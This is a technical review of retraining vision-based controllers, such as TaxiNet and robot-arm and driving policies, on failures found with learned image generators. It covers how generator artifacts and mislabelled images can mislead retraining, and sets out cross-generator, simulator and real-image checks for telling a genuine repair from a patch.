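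Another remedy is to train on a wider set of images that resemble the failure. *Scenic* (2018), which introduces a language for describing simulated scenes, starts from a single image in which a detector mistook one car for three. By varying one feature of the scene at a time, the researchers found that the car's model, its closeness to the camera and the viewing angle all mattered. They then replaced 10% of the 4,000 training images and measured precision, the share of reported cars that are real, on ordinary test scenes. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original failure as replacements lowered precision from 82.9% to 78.7%. Using new images of cars close to the camera raised it to 84.0% when the viewing angle was shallow and to 87.4% when the angle was unrestricted. Recall, the share of real cars that the detector finds, fell by at most about one point in all three cases.

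### Other comparisons at an equal budget

Dreossi and colleagues are often cited as the precedent for retraining on failures, but their main experiment lacks the most important control, which is retraining on the same number of new ordinary images. They pasted cars onto photographs of roads, so they knew every car's position, and trained a detector on 1,500 of these images. It reached 98% precision and recall on ordinary test images, but only 64% precision on a mixed set of images it had got wrong. Retraining with cropped, flipped and blurred versions of half the training images raised precision on that set to 70%. Adding 750 new failures instead raised it to between 77% and 80%, depending on how the researchers had searched for them.

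No detector in this comparison received 750 new ordinary images, so the experiment shows only that new scenes help more than altered copies of old ones, not that failure cases help more than ordinary new images. The test also favours retraining of any kind, because it uses images that the original detector got wrong, and another detector trained on the same data would probably get some of them right by chance. Avoiding this bias requires choosing the hard test images without using the original detector's mistakes.

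The comparison between search methods is more useful, because every method supplied the same number of failures. Evenly spaced sampling gave the best results overall. Cross-entropy sampling raised precision on the mixed set to 78%, but it raised recall only from 76% to 79%, while the other methods raised recall to 88%. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents the testing toolkit Fremont and colleagues used, notes that searches guided by earlier results tend to return similar failures. This may be why Fremont and colleagues gained nothing from their learned distribution.

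*Scenic* has a better-controlled experiment on the same type of detector. The researchers knew that the detector performed poorly when one car partly hid another. They replaced a random 5% of 5,000 training images with such scenes and repeated the training eight times with different random selections. Precision on new scenes with overlapping cars rose from 62.8% to 68.9%, and results on ordinary scenes did not change. In a second experiment, overlapping scenes made up 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the training set. Recall on overlapping cars was 82.1%, 86.9%, 89.7% and 90.1%, so most of the benefit came from the first 20%. Even at 30%, the detector did no worse on ordinary two-car scenes. But both experiments used single images, and detecting more cars does not necessarily improve driving.

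Ankile and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on control. In their simulated task, a robot arm had to place a square nut on a peg. Each method could collect 100 further episodes with a person ready to take over. The policy took object positions as input instead of images, and the researchers trained each version five times.

| Where the new episodes started | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random positions | 85.7% |
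| Evenly spaced positions | 89.6% |
| Observed failures plus untried positions | 92.7% |

In Ankile and colleagues' experiments, more than half of the advantage over random sampling came from spacing the episodes evenly, and targeting failures added about three points. They repeated the training, and the three-point gain was well outside the variation between seeds. TaxiNet also gained three points from targeting failures compared with even sampling, but the rest of its improvement came from a much larger change to the training set.

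They also compared targeted and random starting positions on a real camera-based arm. Averaged over all rounds, targeting raised success from 34% to 46% at inserting a marker in a holder, from 41% to 51% at placing a nut on a peg, and from 11% to 17% at routing a cable. Some of this gain probably comes from better coverage too, but the real-world comparison can't isolate that effect because it has no version with evenly spaced positions alone. The operators also sometimes recorded a complete demonstration from a failed starting position, so the policy's training examples were better in quality as well as better chosen.

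Qi and colleagues found the largest difference between failure data and a similar amount of ordinary data. They fine-tuned a vision-language-action model to pick up trash in a simulated house, with nine to ten hours of extra data in each version. The original model completed 63% of the task's goals on average. Adding successful demonstrations that targeted no failure raised this to 64%, while adding demonstrations of how to avoid or recover from the model's own failures raised it to 84%. They tested one task with 40 episodes per version, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

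The same experiment produced one of the worst results from failure data. When a separate AI agent worked out a recovery for each failure, the score fell to 27%, less than half the model's score without any new data. Qi and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent demonstrations. The robot has many joints and can reach the same object in many ways, and agents working separately chose different motions for similar situations. The high-scoring version used a single recovery program for each type of failure. TaxiNet is less prone to this problem because each image has only one correct position and heading.

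### When targeted data should help

The case for targeting is strongest when ordinary sampling rarely reaches the failures. If a region makes up a share p of ordinary images, getting m images from it takes m/p ordinary images. Targeting therefore reduces the number of images needed to cover the intersection strip by a factor of ten. For one simulated policy that Ankile and colleagues examined, the hardest quarter of starting positions accounted for 95% of the failures, so targeting those positions could reduce the number needed by at most a factor of about four. When failures are spread across most conditions, as they were for the original TaxiNet, ordinary images already cover them, and a broad new training set is the better first step.

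Targeting failures also works only if the image contains enough information to determine the correct output. In darkness or shadow, the centerline is still partly visible, so the network can learn to find it. At the intersection, the markings may be too obscured to determine the aircraft's position, and more images of the same place will not make them clearer. The network might need other cues, such as the far end of the runway, or a memory of earlier images. This could be why the 86% network learned to stay on the runway there but not to follow the centerline.

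The network must also have enough capacity to learn the added cases. Fremont and colleagues suggest larger training sets and a more complex network as ways to improve TaxiNet further. Their training set had a fixed size, so every extra image of the intersection replaced one from elsewhere, and performance in those other places suffered. An engineer who can train on more images can keep the full ordinary set and add a broad sample of difficult conditions, though the drop to 73% is a reason to test the retrained network on ordinary runs as well.

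The value of targeting failures also depends on how one measures success. Fremont and colleagues averaged results over random starting points, and most of their 30-second runs never reached the intersection. But an aircraft that taxis the full length of the runway always crosses the intersection, so a controller that always fails there would never complete a trip. Giving up a little accuracy on the rest of the runway to fix this may be worth it.

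## How retraining can teach the generator's errors

X-Plane supplies a correct label with every image it renders, but a learned generator may not. It may draw two centerlines, or place the aircraft a meter from its labeled position. If a controller fails on such an image, the generator's error may be the only cause, and retraining on the image then prepares the controller for something no camera will record.

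### Missing images and invented images

A generator can be wrong in two ways. It may be unable to produce some real images. For example, a generator trained only on dry runways probably cannot draw a wet one, so a search will miss any failures in the rain and retraining will not fix them. The generator may also produce images with generator artifacts, which are features that no real camera would record in the state given to the generator. Even a flawless-looking image contains an artifact if it shows the aircraft on the centerline when that state puts the aircraft 2 m to the left.

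Researchers who evaluate generators measure the two errors separately. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) defines precision as the fraction of generated images that are realistic, and recall as the fraction of the training data's range that the generator covers. Experiments in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) confirmed the common belief that, among older generators, GANs often produce sharp images with too little variety, while VAEs produce blurry images that cover more of the real range. This would make a VAE the riskier source of training images. Some centerlines in Agarwal and Chinchali's examples look as if fog has blurred them, but the blur might come from the VAE itself.

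A good score on either precision or recall is little evidence of a good score on the other. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) gives the example of a generator with full recall that also produces whole groups of images absent from the real data.

### What the coverage condition leaves out

The coverage assumption that Ma and colleagues need for their safety proofs is a condition on recall. In full, it is

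sup over (s, ω) of inf over z of ‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε

where h is the real camera, ω its surroundings and g the generator. The formula is easiest to read from the inside. For one real image, the infimum finds the latent code whose image comes closest to it. The supremum then picks the real image for which even the closest match is worst, and ε limits how far off that match may be.

Generated images that are not the closest match to any real image do not affect whether the condition holds. Suppose a generator meets the condition, and we add an extra number between 0 and 1 to its latent code. The number has no effect unless it is above 0.5, when it adds a second centerline 3 m to the right of the first. Codes with the extra number below 0.5 still give the same infimum, so the left side of the formula does not change, even though half of the codes now produce an artifact.

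To bound artifacts, the real and generated images have to trade places:

sup over (s, z) of inf over ω of ‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ δ

The second condition requires every generated image to have a real image of the same state within a distance δ. It is much harder to check than the first. A computer can test the first on a sample of real images by searching the latent codes for the best match to each, but testing the second would take a search over real light and weather. An engineer can compare a generated image with recorded images from about the same state, but if none is close, the image may be an artifact or it may show a real condition that nobody has recorded. A failure search is meant to find such unrecorded conditions, and distance from the recorded data cannot distinguish them from artifacts.

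Ma and colleagues need only the first condition. They prove that, under it, every state the vehicle can reach in the world is also one it can reach on generated images, provided each image may vary by ε. So if all the states it can reach on generated images are safe, the vehicle is safe in the world too. But the vehicle may be safe in the world even if some of those states are unsafe, because it may reach the unsafe ones only through artifacts in the images. The training loss covers these states too, so some of the training may go into making the controller safe on artifacts.

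Reducing one error can also increase the other. Katz and colleagues narrowed the range of their GAN's latent numbers to avoid the flawed images produced near the edges of that range. This leaves fewer codes for matching each real image, so ε can only stay the same or grow.

### Why a search collects artifacts

Even a generator that rarely draws artifacts can yield a set of failures made up mostly of artifacts. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 2% of a generator's images are artifacts. The controller has never trained on anything like them and fails on half, while it fails on only 0.5% of the faithful images. A search that draws 100,000 random images and keeps the failures gets these results:

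| Images | Number drawn | Failures before retraining | Failures after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 98,000 | 490 | 392 |
| Artifacts | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,490 | 392 |

About 67% of the failures found are artifacts. The last column assumes that retraining removes all of the artifact failures but only a fifth of the real ones, which is plausible if the artifacts resemble one another and the real failures do not. A new test on the same generator would then find 74% fewer failures, but the failure rate on real images would fall by only 20%.

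In general, if a share a of the images are artifacts, and the controller fails on a share q of them and on a share r of the faithful images, artifacts make up

aq / (aq + (1 − a) r)

of the failures. With q at 50% and r at 0.5%, artifacts already account for half of the failures when they are just 1% of the images. To keep them below a tenth of the failures, the generator could draw no more than about one artifact in 900 images. A precision of 98% sounds high, but what matters for retraining is the precision among failures, which is 33% in this example.

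The problem grows as the controller improves, because the failures found with the generator become less trustworthy as the controller's real faults are corrected. If the controller fails on only 0.05% of faithful images but still fails on half of the artifacts, 95% of the failures found are artifacts.

Random sampling produces artifacts no more often than the generator normally does. A guided search moves toward whatever makes the controller do worse, so if artifacts do that most effectively, it moves toward artifacts. Penalizing unlikely codes, as StressDream does, limits this drift but cannot remove artifacts that typical codes produce. A search that can choose a new code at every step can also choose one that produces an artifact each time.

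### How many failures are usable

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, measured how often a latent search returns unusable failures, though for image classifiers rather than controllers. They started from up to 100 latent codes per generator whose images the classifier got right. A genetic algorithm then altered and recombined the codes for up to 250 rounds, until the classifier made a mistake. Two people looked at each resulting image and chose the class it showed, or said that it showed nothing of the right kind. These are some of the results for the larger of two step sizes:

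| Generator | Images | Failures found | Judged valid | Valid and still in the original class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | Handwritten digits | 99 | 73 | 36 |
| Diffusion | House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| GAN | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| Diffusion | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Diffusion | Photographs of pizza | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Only the images in the last column could go into a training set with their original labels. They range from 4% of the failures for house numbers to 86% for pizza. The low figures may be slight underestimates, because images the two people disagreed on do not count as valid, and small pictures of house numbers are hard to read. People judged only the failures, so the study does not show how many artifacts the generators draw without a search, or how many the search adds.

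A failure was usable if the image was valid and kept its class. For house numbers, a larger step size raised the number of failures found with the diffusion model from 66 to 95 but lowered the number of usable ones from 15 to 4. For handwritten digits, the larger step size raised the number of usable failures from 2 to 36 for the VAE, from 5 to 42 for the GAN and from 6 to 12 for the diffusion model. For the photographs, the number of usable failures changed by at most eight for any generator.

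The GAN takes the desired class as a separate input, so in principle changing the latent code should not change the class. Yet only 5 of the 22 valid photographs still showed the requested class. A conditional runway generator for TaxiNet similarly takes the aircraft's position as a separate input, which may be no more reliable once a search has moved the latent code far enough.

A changed label is also harder to notice than a distorted picture. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) tested five tools that generate failures, including Sinvad, which alters latent codes. Sinvad started from images of house numbers that showed a five. Where both assessors agreed, they accepted 90% of its outputs as house numbers, and two automatic validity checks accepted every output. But only 9% of the valid images still showed a five. Across all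 five tools, an average of 38% of valid images kept their original label.

A person can see that a five has become a one, but few people could tell from a picture of a runway whether the aircraft is 1 m or 2 m from the centerline. For a controller, that 1 m difference may be the whole error.

### What a wrong label does to the steering

Suppose that, given a position p, the generator produces a realistic image of what a camera would record at p + b, and that the original network estimates position correctly from every image. In a test on generated images, the network then estimates p + b, and the aircraft settles where this estimate is zero, which is b meters to one side of the centerline. If b is 2 m, the aircraft violates Boeing's 1.5 m requirement, and the search reports a failure.

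Retraining pairs the image with the label p, so the network learns to subtract b from what it sees. On generated images this corrects the estimate. On real images, which were never out, it introduces an error:

| Network | Settles, on generated images | Settles, on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 2 m from the centerline | On the centerline |
| After retraining | On the centerline | 2 m from the centerline |

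The test on the generator reports a complete success, while the real aircraft has gone from meeting the requirement to breaking it.

An error in the heading label has a similar effect. When the aircraft rolls parallel to the centerline, its true heading error is zero. If the network's heading estimate is off by β degrees, the steering angle is zero only where the position term cancels the heading term, which happens 0.44β/0.74, or about 0.6β, meters from the centerline. An estimate that is off by about 2.5 degrees is enough to violate the 1.5 m requirement.

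In practice, the mislabelled images are mixed with correct ones. If the network cannot distinguish them, it minimizes its squared error by predicting the average of their labels. If a share α of the images with a given appearance have labels that are off by b meters, the aircraft settles αb meters from the line. For example, if a third of those images have labels that are off by 3 m, the aircraft settles 1 m from the line.

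The network might instead recognize generated images by some telltale texture and subtract b only from those. Retraining would then have patched its behavior on generated images and left its behavior on real images unchanged. A realistic image with a wrong label can do more damage than an obvious fake with the same wrong label, because the network applies what it learns from the realistic one to real images too.

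### When artifacts do no harm

Some artifacts leave the label correct. A checkerboard pattern over the grass beside the runway, for example, does not change the aircraft's position. Training on such an image teaches the network to ignore strange textures in the grass, which might help it with real textures it has not seen before. Ordinary augmentation, which usually helps, relies on the same idea. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) allow in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* that generated videos may help a robot policy in this way even when the motion in them is wrong.

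Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, provide the best evidence for this view. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like noise, and real images occupy only a thin surface among them, called the manifold. An ordinary adversarial example adds a faint pattern to an image to make a classifier fail, and this pattern takes the image off the manifold. Stutz and colleagues instead searched for failures *on* the manifold, by changing the latent code of each training image and decoding the result. They trained the classifier to minimize

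Σ max over ‖ζ‖ ≤ η of L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y)

summed over the training images. Here z is the image's latent code, y is its label, dec is the decoder, f is the classifier and L is its loss. The search may change each number in the code by at most η, which they set to 0.3. This is close to Agarwal and Chinchali's method, with a fixed limit on the change instead of a price for it, and with new failures found throughout training.

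The first experiment used a perfect generator, which drew the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and then moved, sheared, scaled and rotated them by formula, so it produced no artifacts. Training on the failures found with it considerably reduced errors on ordinary test images, especially when there were few training images. The benefit remained with a learned generator of the same letters, a cross between a VAE and a GAN. On real handwritten characters, the benefit from a learned generator was smaller but still significant. It dwindled on pictures of clothing, and also on photographs of faces, where most of the generated failures did not look very realistic.

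The benefit shrank as the generator got worse, but Stutz and colleagues report no harm. They expected the benefit to grow as generators improved. For images of clothing and handwriting, they could also get the benefit without a generator, by searching over shifts and rotations known to leave the class unchanged. This search worked better than applying the same changes at random.

Later work on classifiers supports this. *Manifold attack* (2020) reports gains in robustness and ordinary accuracy from a related method, and *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) argues that ordinary adversarial training overlooks failures on the manifold. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues used images from a newer diffusion model to train classifiers to resist faint adversarial patterns, and these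 images helped more than those from an older model. Accuracy under attack beat the previous best by 4.58 percentage points on CIFAR-10, reaching 70.69%, and by 8.03 points on CIFAR-100.

These results carry over to controllers only in part. Wang and colleagues did not search the diffusion model for failures, so artifacts would have been about as common in their training data as in the generator's normal output. Stutz and colleagues did search, but they trained a separate generator for each class, which made it hard for the search to turn one letter into another. Some image changes also matter for a controller but not for a classifier. For example, moving a centerline a few pixels to the left means that the aircraft is in a different position, while a letter A moved by the same amount is still an A.

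So artifacts are probably harmless, and sometimes useful, as long as the label remains correct and the artifact doesn't help predict it. The second condition is easy to overlook, and a driving company found that artifacts in its simulator did help predict the label.

### The driving simulator that gave away the answer

comma.ai makes openpilot, a driver-assistance system that steers ordinary cars under a driver's supervision. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe how the company trained its steering policy in two simulators built from recorded drives. The first simulator estimates the depth of everything in a recorded image and redraws the scene from a slightly different position, as if the car had drifted. The training labels tell the policy how to get back to a path like the human driver's.

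Redrawing leaves smears, holes and wrong reflections, which become more pronounced as the new position moves away from the recorded one. The policy can therefore use them to tell how far the car has drifted, which is most of what it needs to know to choose its steering. Goff and colleagues found that the policy did this. Camera images from a real road don't have these flaws, so a policy that relied on them would lose its cue when the car drifted.

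The paper's remedy is to limit how much information the image-reading part of the policy can pass to the steering part. Adding random noise to the image-reading part's output during training caps the information at roughly 700 bits, or about 88 bytes, per image. The limit is meant to make the network pass on information about lanes and other cars rather than the generator's smears. The paper gives no results without the limit, so it is unclear how much it helped.

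The second simulator is a world model whose images respond too weakly to the car's position. When Goff and colleagues commanded a gradual drift of half a meter, the generated video showed a smaller drift on average over 1,500 runs. They measured the drift with another network, which may be slightly wrong on generated video, but the result suggests a label error like b in the runway example.

However, this error is milder than a constant offset, because it grows with the drift and is zero at the center of the lane. A policy trained on it would overestimate the drift and steer back more firmly than necessary, but the car would still settle in the center.

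Goff and colleagues tested both policies in MetaDrive, a conventional simulator that had supplied none of the training images. Both passed all 24 tests of returning to the lane center, while a policy trained only to imitate recorded drives passed 5. In lane changes, the policy from the redrawing simulator passed all 20 tests, the one from the world model passed 19, and the imitation policy passed 8. The imitation policy had the lowest error in predicting paths on recorded drives, so choosing a policy by that measure would have meant choosing the wrong one.

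A group of 500 openpilot users then drove with the two policies for about two months. They kept the world-model policy switched on for 52% of the distance on their 40,026 trips with it, compared with 48% on 47,047 trips with the other policy. This measures usefulness more than safety, since drivers can take over at any time, but it does show that simulator errors need not ruin a policy. However, Goff and colleagues trained on simulated versions of ordinary driving and did not select images on which the policy failed, so there was no selection effect.

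### World models that show success

World models for robot arms have produced a worse kind of error, in which the video shows a task succeeding although the same motions would fail in reality. Chen and colleagues recorded a clear case in which a simulated robot was supposed to pick up a container and empty it. Given the policy's commands, the world model showed the robot lifting the container and pouring. When the researchers ran the same commands in a physics simulator from a matching starting state, the container did not move.

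*WoVR* (2026) shows the same error for a grasp that succeeds in the generated video and fails in the real world. A failure search on such a world model will miss the failure. If the video goes into training as a success, the policy also learns to repeat commands that do not work. *HaWMPO* (2026) warns that a policy may exploit the world model's biases instead of learning actions that work on a real robot. Checking only the policy's success rate may not expose the problem, since *WorldFailBench* (2026) found substantial gaps in how well seven world models reproduce the way policies fail.

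Chen and colleagues suspect that the world model is biased toward success because it was trained on expert demonstrations, in which the robot nearly always does the right thing. They tested six world models trained this way on 1,750 sequences of commands, some from demonstrations and the rest from slightly altered demonstrations, learned policies or random sampling. In all six models, the generated arm strayed farther from its true path on commands from outside the demonstrations than on those from within them, by 1.0 to 3.5 cm on a measure that also counts rotation. The share of visibly broken videos was also 3 to 7 percentage points higher. Training on a wider range of commands reduced the path error in every model. Errors on unfamiliar commands are a problem for failure searches because a robot about to fail is usually doing something no expert demonstrated.

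The researchers also saw retraining make a policy worse, possibly because of such errors. They reproduced VLAW, a published procedure that alternates between updating a world model on the policy's latest attempts and training the policy on generated videos. On one simulated task, the policy's success rate fell from 59% to 46% after one round and to 14% after two, with 100 test episodes each time. In the generated videos, the researchers found distorted arms and vanishing grippers that passed for progress, as well as plausible motions that did not match the commands. They did not isolate these errors as the cause, and the result comes from one task, but a policy that learns from false successes would be expected to get worse.

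Theory gives a reason to expect such reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

J_world(A) > J_world(B) but J_model(B) > J_model(A)

where J is the average total reward that a policy earns. If A is the old controller and B the retrained one, this is retraining that looks like an improvement in the model and makes things worse in the world. The paper proves that on a large enough set of policies, a world model that distinguishes good policies from bad ones at all must either rank every policy exactly as the world does or reverse at least one pair. A more accurate model does not escape this unless its ranking is perfect.

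The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and it proves only that a reversed pair of policies exists, which retraining may never encounter. The paper also shows that planning over a short enough horizon can avoid a weaker form of exploitation. But because retraining selects policies that score well in the model, it is more likely to encounter a reversed pair than a random choice of policies would be.

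Chen and colleagues changed the procedure by discarding generated videos that showed too little progress or did not match their commands, which removed more than 80% of them. They then tested how much the quality of the world model matters by comparing one trained only on expert demonstrations with their own, which had trained on a wider range of commands. In simulation, policies that started at 52% reached 57% with the expert-only model and 65% with theirs. With 100 test episodes each, chance could explain the gap between the two.

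The results on real robots are stronger. Across four tasks with 25 trials each, the original policies succeeded in 59 of 100 trials. After retraining with the expert-only world model, they succeeded in 61, and on one task, putting pens in a holder, they did slightly worse than before. After retraining with the world model trained on wider data, they succeeded in 78. The two models also differed in design, so the training data may not explain the whole difference.

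## Tests that tell a repair from a patch

Chen and colleagues needed trials on real robots to find out how much their retraining had achieved. Other checks take less work. The less a check shares with the generator used for retraining, the stronger the evidence a good result provides, but the more work the check usually takes.

### A new search on the same generator

The easiest check is to rerun the original search on the retrained controller with the same settings and number of simulated runs. This is a harder test than drawing random latent codes, because the search looks for remaining failures. If the controller now succeeds on the old failure cases but the search finds just as many new failures, the controller has probably memorized the old cases.

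A search that finds no failures after retraining is limited evidence of a repair, because retraining may have flattened the gradients that the search follows without removing the failures. A test on random codes is therefore still worth running. No search that uses this generator can detect whether the controller has learned the generator's errors.

Chance can also make retraining look successful. Suppose a robot controller fails at random in 5% of runs, whatever the starting position. A search that tries 1,000 positions once each finds about 50 failures. If the same controller runs again from those 50 positions without retraining, it succeeds from about 47 of them. A fair test compares the old and new controllers on fresh runs from the same positions.

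In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) searched for inputs on which a world model predicts badly. They fixed the list of inputs, then reran them with new random seeds and tested their closest neighbors. On a simulated pushing task, the average error in the worst runs was 1.25 around the inputs that the search ranked highest and at most 0.61 around control inputs. The model's errors therefore filled whole regions of inputs. When retraining a controller, engineers may take a cluster of similar failures as a sign of a real weakness, but a generator's errors can also produce such a cluster.

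### A second generator

A patch for generator A should do little on a generator B that makes different mistakes. A cross-generator test could run as follows:

1. Train A and B with different architectures and, if possible, on images from different drives or simulators.
2. Confirm that the original controller fails on B as well.
3. Search for failures on A only, and retrain the controller on them.
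4. Run the old and new controllers on B, from the same starting states and with the same latent codes.
5. Run a new search on B against each controller.

Generator B must not be used in any earlier decision, including when to stop training. A latent code has no meaning outside its own generator, so a code that causes a failure in generator A cannot be used directly in B. The test therefore compares failure rates over many codes rather than individual cases.

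B's artifacts make a real repair look smaller than it is. Suppose artifacts cause two thirds of the failures on B, and retraining on A removes a fifth of the controller's real failures but none of the failures caused by B's artifacts. Failures on B then fall by a fifth of a third, or about 7%, even though the real-world failure rate falls by 20%. If the failure rate on B drops from 1.5% to 1.4%, the engineer could not rule out chance even with 100,000 separate runs before and after retraining. Reusing the same states and codes in both sets of runs solves this, because the engineer can see exactly which runs changed.

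Akinwande and colleagues describe a generator that would be a convenient B for the taxiing task. It learns to reproduce simulator images directly, given the aircraft's state and a few physical quantities such as lighting, whereas Katz and colleagues trained theirs as a GAN. It trains in under a minute on one modern GPU and matches held-out images more closely than the GANs for the taxiing and braking tasks, some of which have up to 130 times as many parameters.

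This B has two likely weak points as a test. Its latent numbers only rescale and shift whole channels of the image, which keeps the runway's geometry tied to the state but probably makes it hard to draw a shadow that moves with the time of day. Its training images also come from drives in which the controller received its true position, so they may include few of the states that only a failing controller reaches. If failures caused by shadows remain on this B, they may come from B drawing shadows badly.

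### Whether a generator can draw the condition

Katz and colleagues designed their recall metric to measure what a generator can draw. For each training image oᵢ, recorded in state sᵢ, they compute

dᵢ = min over z of ‖G(z, sᵢ) − oᵢ‖

which is the distance to the nearest image that the generator G can produce in that state. Recall is the share of images for which dᵢ is below a chosen limit. They solve the minimization with a neural network verification tool, so the answer does not depend on where a gradient search happens to stop.

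A distance of 1 is equivalent to turning one pixel from white to black. The metric correctly ranked the better generator above one that had collapsed to views between the painted dashes. The better generator's worst match had the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle, which might still matter to a network that uses that angle to estimate heading.

A good recall score does not rule out artifacts, and neither does Ma and colleagues' coverage condition. Katz and colleagues noticed the flawed images near the edges of their generator's latent box only when they analysed their first verification results. They then narrowed the range of both latent numbers, which removed 36% of the box but barely changed recall. The codes in the removed region had contributed almost nothing to the score, so the generator could have produced nearly any image from them without lowering it.

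For a cross-generator test, the metric is most useful when computed on images that were kept out of B's training and show the condition being tested, such as the runway intersection at dusk. If B cannot generate close matches to those images, an unchanged failure rate on B is weak evidence about the repair.

### Replay in a simulator and on real images

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* describes how X-Plane renders an image from the aircraft's state, the time of day and the cloud cover. To replay a failure in X-Plane, an engineer needs to know which of these conditions the latent code represents, which is simple if the latent numbers are physical quantities. In Katz and colleagues' GAN, the two latent numbers mainly represent the position along the runway, so the engineer could render many positions and choose the image closest to the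 one that caused the failure. If no setting gives a close match, the failure image is either an artifact of the generator or shows a condition that X-Plane cannot render.

Replay in X-Plane can run the whole control loop with correct labels, which makes it a stronger check than a second learned generator. But X-Plane may share errors with a generator that learned from its images. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) addresses the weaknesses of individual simulators by running the same driving tests on two that use different technologies and reporting a failure only when both agree. This method predicted the failures of a detailed digital model of a small physical car better than either simulator did alone. However, it discards any real failure that only one of the simulators can reproduce.

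Real images are the strongest check if they match the failure. For TaxiNet, that means photographs taken from about the same position and heading, in similar light, with an accurate record of the aircraft's position. The old and new networks can then estimate the position from each photograph. This catches errors that every simulator shares, but it tests the networks on single images rather than in closed loop. It also can't cover conditions that nobody has photographed, which are the ones people most want a generator for.

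Together, the checks can locate the problem:

| Result after retraining | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Old cases succeed, but a new search on A finds as many failures as before | The controller memorized the cases |
| Failures gone on A, unchanged on B | A patch, or B cannot draw the condition |
| Fewer failures on A and B, no change in the simulator | A and B share an error, perhaps from the same training images |
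| Fewer failures on A, more in the simulator | The controller learned a wrong label or forgot ordinary cases |
| Fewer failures on A, B and the simulator, same errors on real images | The simulator renders the condition wrongly |
| Improvement on all of them, including matched real images | A repair, at least for the conditions in those images |

### Filtering by latent code

Removing artifacts before retraining is better than discovering their effects afterward, but the filter has to be very good. If two thirds of the failures found are artifacts, a filter that keeps every real failure must reject about 94% of the artifacts to reduce their share of the remaining failures to a tenth.

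The simplest filter looks only at the latent code and avoids unusual ones. A common version is truncation, the pull toward the average code w̄ that Merabishvili and colleagues tested:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Setting ψ to 1 leaves each code unchanged, and setting it to 0 replaces every code with the average. The researchers used StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, and at each value of ψ they tried starting codes until the search found 25 images the classifier got wrong. An image counted as valid if two reviewers accepted it as an example of its original class. The variety score measures how different the valid images look from one another.

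| Images | ψ | Starting codes needed | Judged valid, out of 25 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.0 | 504 | 11 | 0.194 |
| | 0.6 | 455 | 20 | 0.152 |
| | 0.5 | 448 | 17 | 0.143 |
| Clothing | 1.0 | 431 | 23 | 0.240 |
| | 0.8 | 718 | 25 | 0.173 |
| | 0.6 | 392 | 24 | 0.166 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.0 | 275 | 13 | 0.424 |
| | 0.6 | 158 | 17 | 0.383 |
| | 0.5 | 118 | 16 | 0.338 |

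Truncation made failures harder to find for clothing at ψ = 0.8, as one might expect since images near the average should be easier to classify, but it made them easier to find for the small photographs. Its effect on variety was more consistent, with a drop on all three datasets at ψ = 0.6. Stronger truncation did not always produce more valid images. The number of valid digits fell from 20 at ψ = 0.6 to 17 at ψ = 0.5, though a difference of three images could easily be chance.

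An adaptive version lowers ψ for each code only until the image passes automatic checks. For digits, it needed just 161 starting codes, and 15 of the 25 failures were valid. Variety was the highest of any setting (0.252). For the small photographs, it did no better than using no truncation.

The variety lost to truncation may matter more for a controller than for a classifier. The average runway image presumably shows ordinary light, so truncation would tend to remove the dusk and deep shadow that a failure search should explore. The truncation formula is also unsuitable for a diffusion model's starting noise. StressDream's penalty keeps that noise near a shell, and the formula would pull it inside.

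### Filtering by image

Both automatic checks that Riccio and Tonella tested use a VAE trained on the same images as the classifier. The VAE reconstructs each new image, and the check rejects the image if the reconstruction is poor. The checks accepted 84% of the five tools' images on average and agreed with human assessors 78% of the time.

The checks failed on the kind of image that matters here. Two of the five tools create images by altering a generative model's latent code or inner layers. The assessors agreed that 26 images from these tools were invalid, but both checks accepted all 26. Another tool produced 46 black-and-white house numbers that people could read, and both checks rejected all of them. A VAE of this kind responds to familiar edges and textures, and a generator trained on the same photographs can reproduce those textures even when the picture shows nothing recognizable.

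The rate of invalid images varies too widely to plan around a typical figure. Riccio and Tonella's assessors accepted 96% of the handwritten digits on average, but about 15 percentage points fewer of the house numbers. Maryam and colleagues later compared 30 combinations of generator, task and step size, and found that the share of failures judged valid ranged from 23% to 100%. They did not use automatic checks of this type, because such checks cannot detect whether an image has kept its label.

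A more promising approach is to compare the generated image with an ordinary image of the same state. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses diffusion models to redraw a driving simulator's images while the simulator still computes the car's motion. A separate network marks the road in both versions, and the check discards the new version if the two road shapes differ too much. Between 52% and 99% of images were valid, depending on the editing method. The best method lets the diffusion model repaint only what lies outside the road. The check's reported false-positive rate was as low as 3%.

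Unlike a general test of realism, this check examines the part of the image that determines the correct steering. For TaxiNet, X-Plane could render the same state in ordinary light for comparison, and the check could compare the painted lines in the two images. It would have to be precise, because an error of 1 m may shift the lines only slightly.

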